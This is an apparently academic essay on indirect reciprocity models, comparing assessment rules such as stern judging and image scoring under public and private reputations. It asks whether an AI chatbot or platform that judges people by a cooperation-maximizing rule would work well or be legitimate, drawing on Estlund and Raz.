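Uchida and Sasaki proved that if observers make any assessment errors or miss some of what happens, a very large population ends up with half of all opinions good and half bad, at random. In one of their simulations, 100 players began with good reputations, 99 per cent of the players saw each game, and observers misjudged 1 per cent of what they saw. After 50 games, nearly everyone still agreed about each player. After 5,000 games, or about 50 turns as donor for each player, the opinions showed no order.

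### Private assessment

Pires and colleagues give equations for private assessment that can be used to compare the four standard rules. Suppose everyone is a discriminator, and let *r* be the probability that one person thinks well of another. If nobody gossips, the donor's and observer's opinions of the recipient are independent, so there are four cases.

| Donor's opinion of recipient | Observer's opinion of recipient | Probability | Donor's choice | Chance that the observer approves |
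|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | *r*² | Means to help | *P*<sub>GC</sub> |
| Bad | Good | *r*(1 − *r*) | Refuses | *P*<sub>GD</sub> |
| Good | Bad | *r*(1 − *r*) | Means to help | *P*<sub>BC</sub> |
| Bad | Bad | (1 − *r*)² | Refuses | *P*<sub>BD</sub> |

Once reputations have settled,

*r* = *r*² × *P*<sub>GC</sub> + *r*(1 − *r*) × (*P*<sub>GD</sub> + *P*<sub>BC</sub>) + (1 − *r*)² × *P*<sub>BD</sub>.

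Under stern judging, the verdict on an act reverses when the recipient's reputation does. *P*<sub>GC</sub> and *P*<sub>BC</sub> therefore add up to 1, as do *P*<sub>GD</sub> and *P*<sub>BD</sub>, whatever the error rates. If *r* is 0.5, each of the four cases has a probability of 1/4, so the right-hand side is 2/4, which equals *r*. The equation's other solution is greater than 1, so it cannot be a probability.

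A reputation then carries no information about how a person behaves. Half the observers think badly of any given recipient and approve of refusing to help them, while the other half approve of helping. Someone who always helps therefore earns approval half the time, and so does someone who never helps. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by *c* without improving their reputation, so free riders get the highest payoff and take over.

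The next table compares the share of discriminators with a good name under public and private assessment, with both error rates at 0.01.

| Assessment rule | Public assessment | Private assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Simple standing | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Image scoring | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Shunning | 0.34 | 0.01 |

Image scoring gives the same value in both columns because observers ignore the recipient's reputation, as *Convergence of reputations under indirect reciprocity* (2024) also notes. Under shunning, a donor must help someone whom the observer also considers good to earn a good reputation, and this hardly ever happens as good reputations become rarer.

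The high figure of 0.88 for simple standing holds only while everyone is a discriminator. Discriminators now sometimes lose their own good name by refusing people the observer considers good. A person who always helps avoids this risk and has a good name 98 per cent of the time. If *c* is 1 and *b* is 5, she earns about 0.40 more than a discriminator, whereas under public assessment she earned 0.02 less. Unconditional helpers can therefore replace many of the discriminators, and free riders can then exploit the helpers.

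Cooperation is also harder to restore. In a population of free riders and discriminators who use simple standing, discriminators must make up about 34 per cent of the population before they earn more than free riders, compared with 21 per cent under public assessment. Under image scoring, the threshold stays at 21 per cent. Discriminators also lose little below the threshold, because free riders have bad reputations and discriminators refuse to help them.

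Pires and colleagues found that only rules close to image scoring sustain a moderate level of cooperation when everyone judges privately. This reverses their ranking of the language models. Llama 3.3 70B, the model closest to stern judging, has the highest cooperation index of the models they compare when assessment is public, but its index is near zero when assessment is private. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is close to image scoring, produces moderate cooperation in both cases. Gemini 1.5 Pro also does well under public assessment and very badly under private assessment. Most model families have moved from image scoring towards simple standing, so newer versions tend to produce more cooperation if reputations are public and less if they are private.

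Other settings also affect cooperation, even if everyone keeps the same rule. Pires and colleagues report that a larger population generally increases cooperation under the rules of Llama 3.3 70B, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 2, but reduces it under GPT-4o's rule. If people copy higher earners more reliably, cooperation increases under Llama's rule and falls under the other three.

### How much agreement a rule needs

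Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, place public and private models on one scale by calculating how likely one person is to think well of Bob if another does. This probability is 1 when everyone shares one opinion, but if opinions are independent, it is no higher than the chance that a random person thinks well of him.

No second-order rule can make cooperation evolutionarily stable when opinions are independent. Suppose Bob wants a good name and is deciding whether to help Alice while Carla watches. His opinion of Alice tells him nothing about Carla's opinion of her. If a good name is worth more to him than what he gives up by helping, he should help everyone, and if it is worth less, nobody. He never does better by helping only the people he thinks well of. The proof covers a population with one rule and one kind of newcomer. It leaves open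 whether a mixture of strategies could sustain cooperation, and earlier studies found that discriminators using simple standing can coexist with unconditional helpers.

People's opinions are less independent if they witness the same events. When everyone sees every act, stern judging still produces no more agreement than chance, and discriminators cannot persist at any ratio of benefit to cost. Under simple standing, if one person thinks well of someone, another does too about 98 per cent of the time. Cooperation is then stable, but only if help is worth less than about twice its cost. If it is worth more, a good reputation becomes so valuable that a donor should also help people he thinks badly of, in case the observer thinks well of them.

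Enough gossip can make stern judging sustain cooperation where it would otherwise fail. Murase and Hilbe give a formula for the minimum amount. If the recipient gains five times what the helper gives up, 1 per cent of assessments are wrong and every attempt to help succeeds, gossip has to remove about a tenth of the disagreement that would arise if people formed their opinions independently. In a population of 100, on the scale that Pires and colleagues use, this takes about 11 exchanges in which one person adopts another's opinions.

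At that level, stern judging can resist players who act differently, but discriminators help in only about 56 per cent of encounters. By the same equations, they need about 67 exchanges to help in 90 per cent. The exchanges also have to continue, because new observations keep producing disagreements.

The rest of the leading eight have the same problem to different degrees. In 2018, Hilbe and colleagues simulated these rules with private, noisy and incomplete information. According to Schmid and colleagues, such simulations suggest that the leading eight lose much of the advantage they have under public assessment. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* reports that the eight rules differ in how quickly a population recovers from a single disagreement. The key factor is the verdict on a well-regarded donor who helps a badly regarded recipient, as Bob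 does when he covers Alice's shift.

### Judging by more than one act

In most of these models, an observer forms an opinion of Bob from one act, although people who work with him have seen many. Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news service, describes a 2024 study in which Michel-Mata and colleagues modeled observers who consider more than one act. The most successful approach in their model was to "look twice, forgive once", which means considering two of a person's acts and helping that person if at least one was good.

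This works even though everyone judges privately and nobody gossips. The equation for private assessment shows why. Let *g* be the probability that a single act earns approval. If an observer considers two independent acts, both fail with probability (1 − *g*)², so a person has a good name with probability

*r* = 1 − (1 − *g*)².

When observers forgive half of all bad acts, the choice between stern judging, image scoring and simple standing has almost no effect on *r*, the share of discriminators with a good name. In a population of discriminators with both error rates at 0.01, this forgiveness raises *r* from 0.50 to more than 0.99 under stern judging, and from 0.34 to more than 0.99 under image scoring. Under simple standing, *r* also exceeds 0.99. Only shunning can still fail, because bad names spread if fewer than about 62 per cent of people have a good name at the start.

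In the study, the approach also survived competition from players who always helped, never helped, looked at more acts or forgave a different share of them. Looking at more than two acts brought no further benefit. An AI could easily apply the approach by asking the user about another occasion before judging Bob. But if Bob had covered a shift for a reliable colleague the week before, his decision about Alice would make no difference to his reputation.

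Replacing the two labels with a score can also help. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* finds that cooperation can remain stable despite noisy information when people privately add up their assessments of each person over time. Bob would gain or lose a point for what he did about Alice's shift, instead of being labeled good or bad for that one act.

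### Personal experience

Many people who judge Bob have dealt with him themselves. *Reputation or personal experience?*, a 2026 account by the researchers who modelled this situation, describes a strategy called "tolerant integrated reciprocity". A donor following it refuses to help only if the recipient has a bad reputation and has also refused to help that donor.

In simulations, this strategy maintained cooperation under more assessment rules than strategies that used reputation alone. The difference was clearest when people often made mistakes in acting and judging. The strategy was most robust when combined with standing, a rule under which a good donor can help a bad recipient and keep a good reputation. If Alice had once covered for Bob, he would cover for her under this strategy even if her reputation was bad, and observers who used standing would not think worse of him.

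In *A model of local and global reciprocity*, Kawakatsu, Murase and colleagues (2026) model players who each belong to a small neighbourhood and also meet strangers from a much larger population. Players see how their neighbours behave but know strangers only by public reputation. Everyone judges by image scoring, including when they hear how someone has treated a neighbour.

When players meet only strangers, image scoring does not make discriminators stable. In this model, players who copy a neighbour's latest act and help strangers with good reputations can resist both unconditional helpers and free riders, provided that neighbourhoods are small and encounters with neighbours and strangers are suitably balanced. Under these conditions, an observer doesn't need to consider whom Bob refused.

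The researchers also found that when a neighbour's public reputation conflicted with his behaviour towards those nearby, cooperation was highest if players overlooked whichever was unfavourable. Overlooking bad behaviour towards neighbours generally mattered more than overlooking a bad public reputation. Both this model and tolerant integrated reciprocity favour acting forgivingly, but with different assessment rules.

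### Groups instead of pairs

A recipient in the donation game has one reputation, but a group can include some people with good reputations and others with bad ones. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* replaces the donation game with a game in which each of three players can pay 1 into a common pool. The players then split *R* times the total equally. If *R* is 2, each contribution adds 2 to the amount they split, but the contributor gets back only two thirds of what he paid.

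An assessment rule for this game consists of 12 verdicts, one for each combination of the player's act, the player's own reputation and the number of good players among the other two. The most robust rules share five of these verdicts. Contributing is good and refusing is bad if both other players are good, whatever the player's own reputation. A good player also stays good by refusing if exactly one of the others is bad. The researchers summarize this as "all good, help; one bad, halt".

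The other seven verdicts can be good or bad, which gives 2⁷ = 128 successful rules. When *R* is 2, the search also found many less robust combinations of a rule and a way of acting, bringing the total to 656. Only the 128 remain when *R* falls to 1.1, and 24 of those remain when it falls to 1.02.

Suppose Bob has to decide whether to stay late and count the stock with Alice and a reliable colleague. He keeps his good name under all 128 rules if he goes home, but loses it under half of them if he stays. In this model, a rule can therefore include or omit the harsh verdict that distinguishes stern judging from simple standing, even though everyone shares one opinion of each person.

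Groups also create a tipping point under 12 of the 128 rules. If too few people have good names, almost everyone ends up with a bad one. These rules make it hard for people with bad names to recover when they rarely meet enough good people. Wrongly giving people bad names much more often than good ones makes the problem worse. Before choosing one of these rules, a developer would need to know how many people already had bad names.

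### Stereotypes

An observer who does not know Bob may judge him by the reputation of waiters in general. In their 2024 model, Kawakatsu and colleagues assume that observers form a stereotype by judging one random member of a group and applying the verdict to everyone in it. If one waiter lets down a colleague, the cooks may think badly of all waiters, including Bob.

How widely people share information matters more for cooperation than how accurately it describes each person. Stereotypes are less accurate than opinions of individuals, but if people share stereotypes more widely, a population of discriminators cooperates most when everyone uses them and ignores what individuals have done. If people share opinions of individuals more widely, relying on those opinions works best.

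The rules also differ when each group forms its own shared opinions. People then help members of their own group more often than outsiders, although no strategy in the model depends on group membership. Members of a group agree about whom to help, so they seldom condemn one another for helping the wrong person. This favouritism is strongest under stern judging, probably because that rule punishes disagreements harshly.

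Under some conditions, an AI that only tried to maximize cooperation would have to judge Bob by what another waiter did. Few people would consider that a fair way to judge him.

### Judging the person who was refused

Observers usually update their opinion of the donor but not of the recipient. *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates* (Murase and Hilbe, 2023) lets observers update both, in a model with public reputations. Kobe University describes a 2026 study in which Tham and colleagues extended this idea to people who judge privately.

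One rule for judging recipients, "recipient image scoring", worked especially well. Observers think well of anyone who receives help and badly of anyone who is refused it. Suppose one cook wrongly believes Alice is reliable. When Bob refuses to help her, that cook starts to think badly of her, as the rest of the kitchen already does. Observers therefore come to agree without needing to gossip.

Tham and colleagues tested more than a million combinations of rules and found 61 that produced high cooperation and resisted alternatives. All 61 changed the recipient's reputation in some way.

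If Bob refuses Alice because he dislikes her, or because he is ill that night, observers who use recipient image scoring still think worse of her, even though she has only asked. The next colleague then has a reason to refuse her, and another refusal damages her reputation again. Tham warns that the same tendency could contribute to exclusion or bullying if people treat someone badly because others do. She also says that researchers still need to find out whether people judge recipients this way.

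An AI that applied this rule to a user's story would count Alice's refusal against her. The cooperation index would measure the benefits of agreement but not the injustice to her. So high cooperation in the model is a poor reason to apply the rule to real people without considering why they were refused.

### The argument from fragility

An evolutionary model can show that a rule sustains the most cooperation under stated assumptions. A developer can use that result only if they know the assumptions are close enough to the real setting for the same rule to do best there. If small, realistic changes to the assumptions reverse the ranking of rules, and nobody knows which version describes the setting, the result gives only weak guidance. According to the argument from fragility, anyone who wants an AI to judge by the cooperation-maximizing rule is in this position.

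The change from public to private assessment supports the argument best, because it alters only how people form opinions. Under public assessment, stern judging has an index of 0.96 and image scoring has 0.51. Under private assessment, stern judging falls to near zero and image scoring stays at 0.51. If a developer is unsure which version applies and gives public assessment a probability of *p*, stern judging has an expected index of about 0.96*p*. It beats image scoring only if *p* is greater than 0.51/0.96, or about 53 per cent.

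A platform that publishes one rating for each member could reasonably claim to exceed 53 per cent, but a chatbot in private conversations could not. Most real settings lie between these two, so the calculation is only a guide. Still, it shows how much a developer would have to know before the high public score could count in favour of stern judging.

Some of the other studies support the argument less directly. They change the game, the information people have or the ways they can act, and several allow only one or two assessment rules. They show that cooperation is possible without stern judging in many settings, but they don't show that stern judging would always fail in those settings. With two acts per judgement, stern judging seems to do about as well as the alternatives.

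In nearly all these models, under the successful rules, helping a recipient with a good reputation is good and refusing is bad, so an AI can apply those judgments with some confidence. The ranking of rules depends on the model's assumptions only where the recipient has a bad reputation, which is also where the majority rule and the cooperation-maximizing rule disagree.

### A rule that does well across models

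A developer could look for a rule that does reasonably well under many assumptions, even if it is never the best. Image scoring is one candidate because its index is the same under public and private assessment. But it does worse than stern judging and simple standing when assessment is public, and it gives Bob a bad reputation for refusing to help someone who never helps others.

If everyone is a discriminator, simple standing looks better than image scoring because it gives far more people a good name, whether reputations are public or private. Once other strategies compete, image scoring does better when reputations are private. A developer's choice of a robust rule therefore depends on how they measure success and which models they include.

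He also can't settle the matter by counting models. Theorists often choose assumptions to keep the mathematics manageable or to isolate one mechanism, so the number of models that assume public reputations is little evidence that reputations are public in a restaurant.

The verdict that Bob should not lose his good name for helping someone with a bad one nevertheless fares well under a wide range of assumptions. Image scoring and simple standing both include it, and it limits the spread of disagreement. Half of the successful rules for groups of three are also compatible with it. Its main weakness is that unconditional helpers can become common, which gives free riders a chance to exploit them. A developer who adopted it would accept less cooperation in the ideal public model in return for protection against the collapse that stern judging suffers when people disagree.

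### Building the conditions a rule needs

The developer could also change the setting to suit the rule, by giving the AI a common record of what people did. The fragility argument would then be much weaker, because the developer would know how people form reputations.

Such a developer can measure agreement on Murase and Hilbe's scale. With help worth five times its cost and 1 per cent of assessments wrong, stern judging is stable in the gossip model if, when one person thinks well of Bob, at least 60 per cent of others can be expected to agree. Agreement has to reach about 95 per cent for discriminators to help in 90 per cent of encounters. A platform could ask pairs of members about the same person and see whether they agree that often.

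However, Murase and Hilbe note that producing agreement may require resources, which their calculations do not include. A shared record also gives everyone the same mistaken opinion when it contains an error. If the record wrongly lists Alice as a shirker, she cannot turn to a colleague who knows better, because the arrangement depends on that colleague accepting the record.

An argument for stern judging would then also have to justify keeping the record. A marketplace may already need ratings to protect buyers from fraud, so using them to assess sellers would take little extra monitoring, but a restaurant would have to start monitoring its staff to apply a rule that most of them do not hold. Considering two acts before judging Bob would be a much smaller change, and the calculation above suggests that it would protect reputations under several rules.

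### What people's leniency may reveal

People might avoid stern judging because it works badly in the conditions they live in. If societies with lenient rules cooperated more, those rules could have spread through learning or natural selection. Most people's approval of Bob for covering Alice's shift would then be evidence that the public models omit something important, such as disagreement.

The pattern of people's judgements gives this idea some support. If "neutral" means that a refusal earns a good name half the time, the equation for private assessment gives discriminators who judge as people do a good name about 83 per cent of the time, down from 96 per cent under public assessment. If "neutral" means that the donor's reputation stays the same, a version of the equation that includes this gives about 87 per cent, down from 98 per cent. Under stern judging the fall is much larger, from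 98 to 50 per cent.

Yamamoto and colleagues also note that the approval of helpers in their 2025 experiment matches findings from models of private assessment. Michel-Mata, an anthropologist and biologist, thinks societies with complex rules of judgement and public institutions to enforce agreement are the exception. If he is right, most people have had to judge others without the shared record that stern judging requires.

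But a common rule need not be good for cooperation. In the model of stereotypes, stereotyping can spread and be hard to displace even when it reduces cooperation for everyone. Players copy what benefits them individually, which may not be best for the group. Murase and Hilbe's stability results also concern newcomers who act differently but judge by the same rule as everyone else, so we can learn little from them about how a lenient assessment rule would replace a stern one.

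The size of early human groups, however, is a reason to expect people to judge sternly. Murase and Hilbe argue that opinions align more easily in small populations. If people's rules developed in small communities where everyone knew what everyone else did, reputations there may have been close to public. Stern judging has the highest cooperation index in small populations with public reputations. To explain why people did not become stern, one would have to show that disagreement was common even in small groups, or that something else put stern judges at a disadvantage.

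There are also simpler explanations. People may approve of anyone who gives something up for another person, or find it tiring to track who deserved help. They may also think that Alice's past laziness does not make it wrong to be kind to her now. The full pattern has so far appeared only in Japanese samples, so it is risky to treat it as a product of human evolution.

The inference therefore gives a developer some reason to doubt the public models, but little reason to think that the majority rule sustains the most cooperation. It is weaker on a platform with one shared record, where any advantage that leniency has under private assessment would not matter.

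Researchers could test whether leniency is a response to disagreement by comparing people who rely on shared ratings with people who rely on their own impressions. If it is, people used to shared ratings should be readier to condemn someone for helping a bad recipient. Participants in the 2025 experiment all read the same descriptions of each person's reputation and still approved of donors who helped bad recipients. However, habits formed over years of disagreement might not change during one questionnaire.

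## When an AI and its users judge by different rules

Most models of indirect reciprocity give everyone the same assessment rule. Pires and colleagues also assume that everyone consults one language model and fully adopts its opinion. Neither assumption would hold if a developer switched a chatbot to stern judging. Its users would still judge leniently, and only some would accept its verdicts. Pires and colleagues suggest that future models let different language models influence different parts of the population.

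Until someone builds such a model, the best evidence comes from models of people who judge by different rules. Theorists designed these models for human groups and institutions, so applying them to AI judges is an inference.

The table shows what happens to Bob's reputation under the typical human judgement and under stern judging when Alice asks him to cover her shift. Where people gave neutral ratings, the table lists his reputation as unchanged.

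| Bob's choice | Typical user | AI using stern judging |
|---|---|---|
| Covers Alice's shift | Good | Bad |
| Refuses | Reputation unchanged | Good |

If Bob helps, the user and the AI judge him in opposite ways. If he refuses, they disagree only if he already had a bad reputation. In that case, the AI restores his reputation, while his colleagues still think badly of him.

### How often the verdicts clash

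The two rules can clash only when the recipient has a bad name. Among discriminators who use simple standing, about 2 per cent of people have one under public assessment and about 12 per cent under private assessment. The next table applies both figures to 10,000 encounters. It assumes that the AI and its users agree about everyone beforehand, that nobody makes mistakes, and that donors are as likely as recipients to have a bad name.

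| Per 10,000 encounters | 2% have a bad name | 12% have a bad name |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient has a bad name | 200 | 1,200 |
| AI and users disagree about the donor, if every donor helps | 200 | 1,200 |
| The same, if half of donors help the badly regarded | 102 | 672 |
| The same, if every donor refuses the badly regarded | 4 | 144 |

The number of clashes therefore depends heavily on how people act. Discriminators rarely cause one because they refuse to help recipients with bad reputations, but people who help everyone cause one each time they help such a recipient.

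An AI could avoid most disagreements with its users by using staying, the rule Sasaki and colleagues proposed. Under this rule, a donor's reputation doesn't change when the recipient is bad. The AI would agree with users about every refusal. If every donor helped, it would disagree with them only about donors who already had a bad reputation, which is 4 cases in 10,000 at the lower figure and 144 at the higher one.

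### How one clash leads to others

Suppose the AI keeps its own record of everyone's reputation. Bob covers Alice's shift, so his colleagues think well of him, but the AI's record lists him as bad. He then asks Carla for a lift home. Their colleagues will approve if she agrees and disapprove if she refuses, and the AI will do the opposite. Whatever Carla does, the AI and the colleagues will disagree about her too.

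Bob's reputation recovers in the AI's record when he next helps someone the AI rates as good. By then, on average, one other person has helped Bob and received a bad reputation for it. The number of disputed reputations therefore doesn't shrink by itself, and each new mistake can add to it.

A short calculation shows how quickly this happens. Suppose the colleagues think well of everyone and always help, while the AI starts with 2 per cent of them wrongly listed as bad and misjudges 1 per cent of acts. After everyone has had about 12 turns as donor, the AI lists 12 per cent as bad. After about 32 turns it lists a quarter, and the share keeps rising towards half. The AI's record would therefore become useless even though the colleagues never disagree with one another.

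A chatbot that keeps no record avoids this problem, because it takes each recipient's reputation from the user. But its verdicts can still cause disagreement among users. If a share *a* of Bob's colleagues adopt the AI's bad opinion of him and the rest think well of him, two randomly chosen colleagues disagree about him with probability 2*a*(1 − *a*). That is 18 per cent if a tenth of them adopt the AI's opinion, 50 per cent if half do, and zero if all or none of them do.

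### A stern group among lenient people

*Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (Kessinger, Tarnita and Plotkin, 2022) models a population divided into "gossip groups". Members of a group share one opinion of everyone in the population, but each group can have its own assessment rule. Everyone meets everyone else, once as donor and once as recipient. In the main analysis of competing rules, everyone is a discriminator. People compare payoffs with others and may move to a group whose members earn more, adopting its rule and its opinions.

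This is fairly close to a population in which some people follow one AI with a shared record and the rest follow local gossip. The next table uses the paper's equations for a stern-judging group and a simple-standing group. The recipient of help gains five times what the helper gives up, and both error rates are 2 per cent. The simple-standing group stands in for people who follow the human pattern, because its members also approve of everyone who helps.

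| Share in the stern group | Encounters that end in help | Average payoff, stern group | Average payoff, lenient group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94% | – | 3.77 |
| 10% | 87% | 2.44 | 3.60 |
| 25% | 83% | 3.04 | 3.41 |
| 50% | 86% | 3.56 | 3.31 |
| 75% | 91% | 3.73 | 3.30 |
| 90% | 93% | 3.76 | 3.31 |
| 100% | 94% | 3.77 | – |

When a tenth of the population is stern, stern people think well of only about 57 per cent of others. They refuse to help many people whom the lenient majority regards as good, so the majority thinks well of only about 57 per cent of stern people. These early followers of the stern rule lose most, but lenient people also lose because stern people often refuse to help them.

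The advantage passes from the lenient group to the stern group when the stern group reaches about 36 per cent of the population. At 50 per cent, the lenient group thinks well of 83 per cent of stern people, while the stern group thinks well of only 75 per cent of lenient people. Stern people therefore receive more help from the lenient group than they give it. This gives others a reason to join them, although both groups still earn less than everyone did at the start.

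Kessinger and colleagues find that, for most pairs of rules, each group grows if it starts above a certain size and shrinks if it starts below it. For stern judging, that size is less than half the population against simple standing or L1, the leading-eight rule closest to human judgements. Against image scoring, a stern group can grow from any size. A developer would therefore need to know which lenient rule people hold before predicting whether a stern minority would spread.

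The table also illustrates the transition problem, in which a rule that works well when everyone follows it can do harm while only some people do. Cooperation falls by up to about 11 percentage points during the change from lenient to stern judging. It is no higher in the last row than in the first because the calculation includes only discriminators. Stern judging has a higher cooperation index when people who always help or never help can also spread, a benefit the table leaves out.

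These results hold only if the stern group shares its opinions. When Kessinger and colleagues let people judge privately under competing rules, stern judging did poorly and simple standing beat the other second-order rules across a range of benefits. A chatbot that taught its users stern judging without giving them a common record would be closer to private judging.

### Several AIs with separate records

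People also use different AIs. Suppose that developers all chose stern judging but each AI kept its own record. In the gossip-group model, each AI's users would form a separate group with the same rule. With equal groups and 2 per cent error rates, discriminators help in about 94 per cent of encounters if there is one group, 70 per cent if there are two and 64 per cent if there are three. (The paper itself gives 93 and 71 per cent for one and two groups.)

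If recipients gain only twice what helpers give up, free riders can invade once there are three such groups. Simple standing holds up much better, and with two groups discriminators still help in about 91 per cent of encounters. Developers who agreed on stern judging would therefore also have to agree on people's reputations, which might require competing companies to share data about their users.

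Cooperation can recover if people mostly deal with members of their own group, because they then meet fewer people who disagree with them. Kessinger and colleagues found that a preference for dealing with one's own group tends to spread, unless dealing with outsiders is more rewarding. They warn that this preserves cooperation but brings "social isolation or tribalism". An AI that divided a town into followers and non-followers could give both sides a reason to avoid each other.

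### When following a public verdict pays

*Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation* also studies when people would give up their own judgement. The researchers simulated 50 discriminators who judged privately, then let one of them follow an institution that publishes a verdict on each person. Help was worth five times what the helper gave up, and both error rates were 2 per cent. The researchers ran 2,500 simulations for each combination of settings and counted how often the whole population came to follow the institution. By chance alone, this would happen in 2 per cent of runs.

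When everyone used stern judging, strict institutions spread much more readily than tolerant ones. A strict institution calls someone good only if all or nearly all its members agree, while a tolerant institution needs only one or a few members to agree.

The difference comes from what the first follower does. Stern judges who form their own opinions end up thinking well of only about half the population. Someone who follows a tolerant institution sees most people as good and helps them, but half of the observers still condemn her, so she gives more than others do without gaining a better reputation. Someone who follows a strict institution sees most people as bad and refuses to help them, so she gives less and is still condemned only half the time.

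A strict institution therefore attracts its first followers by letting them give less. As more people follow it, they begin to agree with one another and good reputations become more common. Tolerant institutions can also spread under stern judging, but only if help is worth roughly 50 times as much to the recipient as what the helper gives up.

Once everyone follows the institution, people who return to private judgement do worse in most of the cases studied, including strict stern judging. They sometimes refuse to cooperate with someone the institution judges good, and everyone else then refuses to cooperate with those who refused. This makes adoption hard to reverse. If people came to depend on an AI's verdicts in the same way, a user could lose by acting on his own opinion of Alice, even if he knew her better than the AI did.

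These results differ from those for the small stern group above because the populations start out different. Here everyone already uses stern judging but disagrees about who is good, so a good reputation has little value and an early follower loses little by refusing to help people. In the gossip-group calculation, early followers lose much more because they start among lenient people who agree with one another. The people in the Japanese experiments are closer to that lenient population, so the strict institution's success is weak evidence that a stern AI would win followers.

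Private judges can also reduce disagreement by considering the donor's opinion of the recipient. If Bob sincerely believed Alice was reliable, they would treat him as someone who had helped a good colleague. The researchers call this empathy and found that populations with a lot of it usually had less to gain from following an institution. A chatbot could do something similar by asking the user what Bob knew about Alice.

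### Populations with many rules

Real populations probably use more than two rules. *A norm knockout method on indirect reciprocity to reveal indispensable norms* (Yamamoto, Okada and colleagues, 2017) simulated competition between all 16 second-order rules among 500 players. The players formed their own opinions of each other, helped anyone they thought good and inherited rules from players with high payoffs. Recipients gained five times what the helper gave up, and each simulation ran for 1,000 generations of 500 rounds.

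When players made no mistakes, shunning often became the most common rule first, followed by stern judging and then by simple standing and other lenient rules. With an error rate of only 0.1 per cent, cooperation usually developed without stern judging becoming common. The rules that lasted all counted helping as good, whatever the recipient's reputation.

The researchers then repeated the simulations, removing one rule at a time to learn what each did. Cooperation failed to develop without shunning or without image scoring. When players made mistakes, it also failed to develop without simple standing. It did not depend on stern judging in the same way.

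Shunning was necessary because it could hold out against players who condemned everyone and so never helped, but only if image scoring was also present. Both rules became less common after cooperation had developed. A rule with few followers can therefore help a population escape from widespread refusal to help. If an AI persuaded everyone to judge alike, it might remove rules that the population would need later. This is a conjecture, because the researchers removed only one rule at a time and did not test whether a population that already cooperated could do without these rules.

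Murase and Hilbe studied a much larger set of 2,080 combinations of a third-order assessment rule and a way of acting. They introduced new combinations so rarely that each one either took over or died out before the next appeared. Players judged one another privately, and in a single population of 50, cooperation stayed below 20 per cent.

Some cooperative rules, including L1 and staying, could displace players who never helped. But unconditional helpers could then replace those rules, sometimes after an intermediate rule had spread, and this allowed free riders to return. A rule that seems strong against a few chosen rivals can therefore fail when many others are possible.

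When Murase and Hilbe divided the population into many groups, cooperation was almost complete under a wide range of conditions. Players met only members of their own group and usually copied them, but occasionally copied someone from outside. A few groups of free riders survived and prevented unconditional helpers from taking over everywhere. L1 did best in this setting, while stern judging remained rare.

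Kessinger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about stern judging mainly because people in the same group share opinions in their model, whereas in Murase and Hilbe's model they can still disagree about Bob.

### Sudden, gradual or no change

A developer who still wants to introduce stern judging could try to switch everyone at once. In the gossip-group calculation, this skips the intermediate levels of adoption, where cooperation suffers, and if 90 per cent of people comply, cooperation is only about 1 percentage point lower than at full adoption. With one shared record, reputations also settle quickly. If everyone is a discriminator, about 96 per cent have a good reputation after each person has been a donor once, even if everyone started with a bad one.

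The danger is that far fewer people comply. If only a quarter of the population switches, cooperation falls to 83 per cent and the followers have a reason to stop following. A platform that controls its members' ratings could plausibly switch them all at once, although members might still act on their own opinions. The maker of a chatbot could change every answer overnight but could not make users believe the answers. Even if the switch worked, it might be unfair to judge people by a rule they don't know.

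If the developer won over users one at a time, the population would have to pass through the worst part of the table. The early followers would earn less than everyone else, so in the model the change would stall before it reached 36 per cent. Real users might not connect a refused favour with the AI's advice, so they might continue anyway, and the harm would then last longer.

A better gradual method would be to introduce the rule one workplace or platform at a time. If people deal mostly with others in the same place, nearly everyone they meet follows the same rule and uses the same record. Kessinger and colleagues found that stern judging can spread from a smaller initial share of people when people prefer to interact within their own group. Bob's restaurant could adopt it without waiting for the rest of the town, but disputes would return whenever staff dealt with customers or suppliers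 who judged differently.

The developer could instead let the AI follow its users' rule. This would add no clash between rules, and nobody would lose a good reputation during a transition, but it would give up any extra cooperation that stern judging might eventually bring. If the AI followed each user's own rule, existing disagreements would remain, because it would tell each of two colleagues who judge Bob differently that they were right.

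On present evidence, following its users' rules is the safer default for a chatbot, because its developer can't ensure that most people adopt its verdicts or share a record. A platform could first test a stern rule in a few separate communities. It would need to measure how many members accept the verdicts and whether people who ignore the AI receive less help than before.

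## Legitimacy: who may set the rule by which people are judged

A platform that controls its members' ratings could start rating them all by stern judging overnight. Suppose one does, and its members help one another more as a result, as the models predict. Bob then covers a shift for Alice, who has a bad rating, and loses his own good rating for it. The rule may be correct in the sense that its good effects outweigh its bad ones, but Bob can still ask what gave the platform the right to judge him by it.

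Estlund (2007), in *Democratic Authority*, defines authority as the moral power to create duties by giving commands. He defines legitimacy as the moral permission to issue and enforce commands, which comes from the process that produced the commands. Estlund writes about states, but the definitions also fit a platform. If the platform's policy gives Bob no duty to refuse Alice, the platform has no authority over him. If it wrongs him by lowering his rating, it acts illegitimately, even if everyone would have been better off had he refused.

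### Why knowing better is not enough

Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better than others what to do, but he denies that those people may therefore rule. He calls this inference the "expert/boss fallacy" and replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Even doctors, he points out, get the right to treat patients mainly from the patients' consent and not from medical knowledge. A developer would be reasoning the same way if it argued that an AI should judge everyone by the rule that sustains the most cooperation because researchers know which rule that is.

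Estlund argues that expertise gives someone authority over others only if people can accept the justification for that authority from every qualified point of view. He disqualifies some views, such as those of people who are vicious or want to dominate others, but a view does not have to be true to qualify. Even if the pope knew God's will, a state could not legitimately coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine. The atheists would be mistaken, but their doubt would be reasonable enough to block the justification.

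A colleague who thinks Bob was kind to cover Alice's shift is neither vicious nor domineering. She can also reasonably doubt the experts, because stern judging fails in the models when people form their opinions privately. *Political Authority and Expertise* argues that political decisions often concern complex issues on which sufficiently robust expertise is not available. Choosing an assessment rule for a whole town looks like one of those issues, because theorists can calculate what follows from each model but can't yet say which model describes the town.

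### Raz's test

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz connects authority much more closely to good judgement. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks what could justify subjecting one person's will to another's. He defends the "service conception", on which an authority's job is to help people do what they already have reason to do. Under his "normal justification thesis", an authority has a claim on a person if she would follow her own reasons better by obeying it than by relying on her own judgement. For example, a cook with no training in food safety already has a reason not to make his customers ill, and he will act on it better by following an inspector's instructions than by judging food by its smell.

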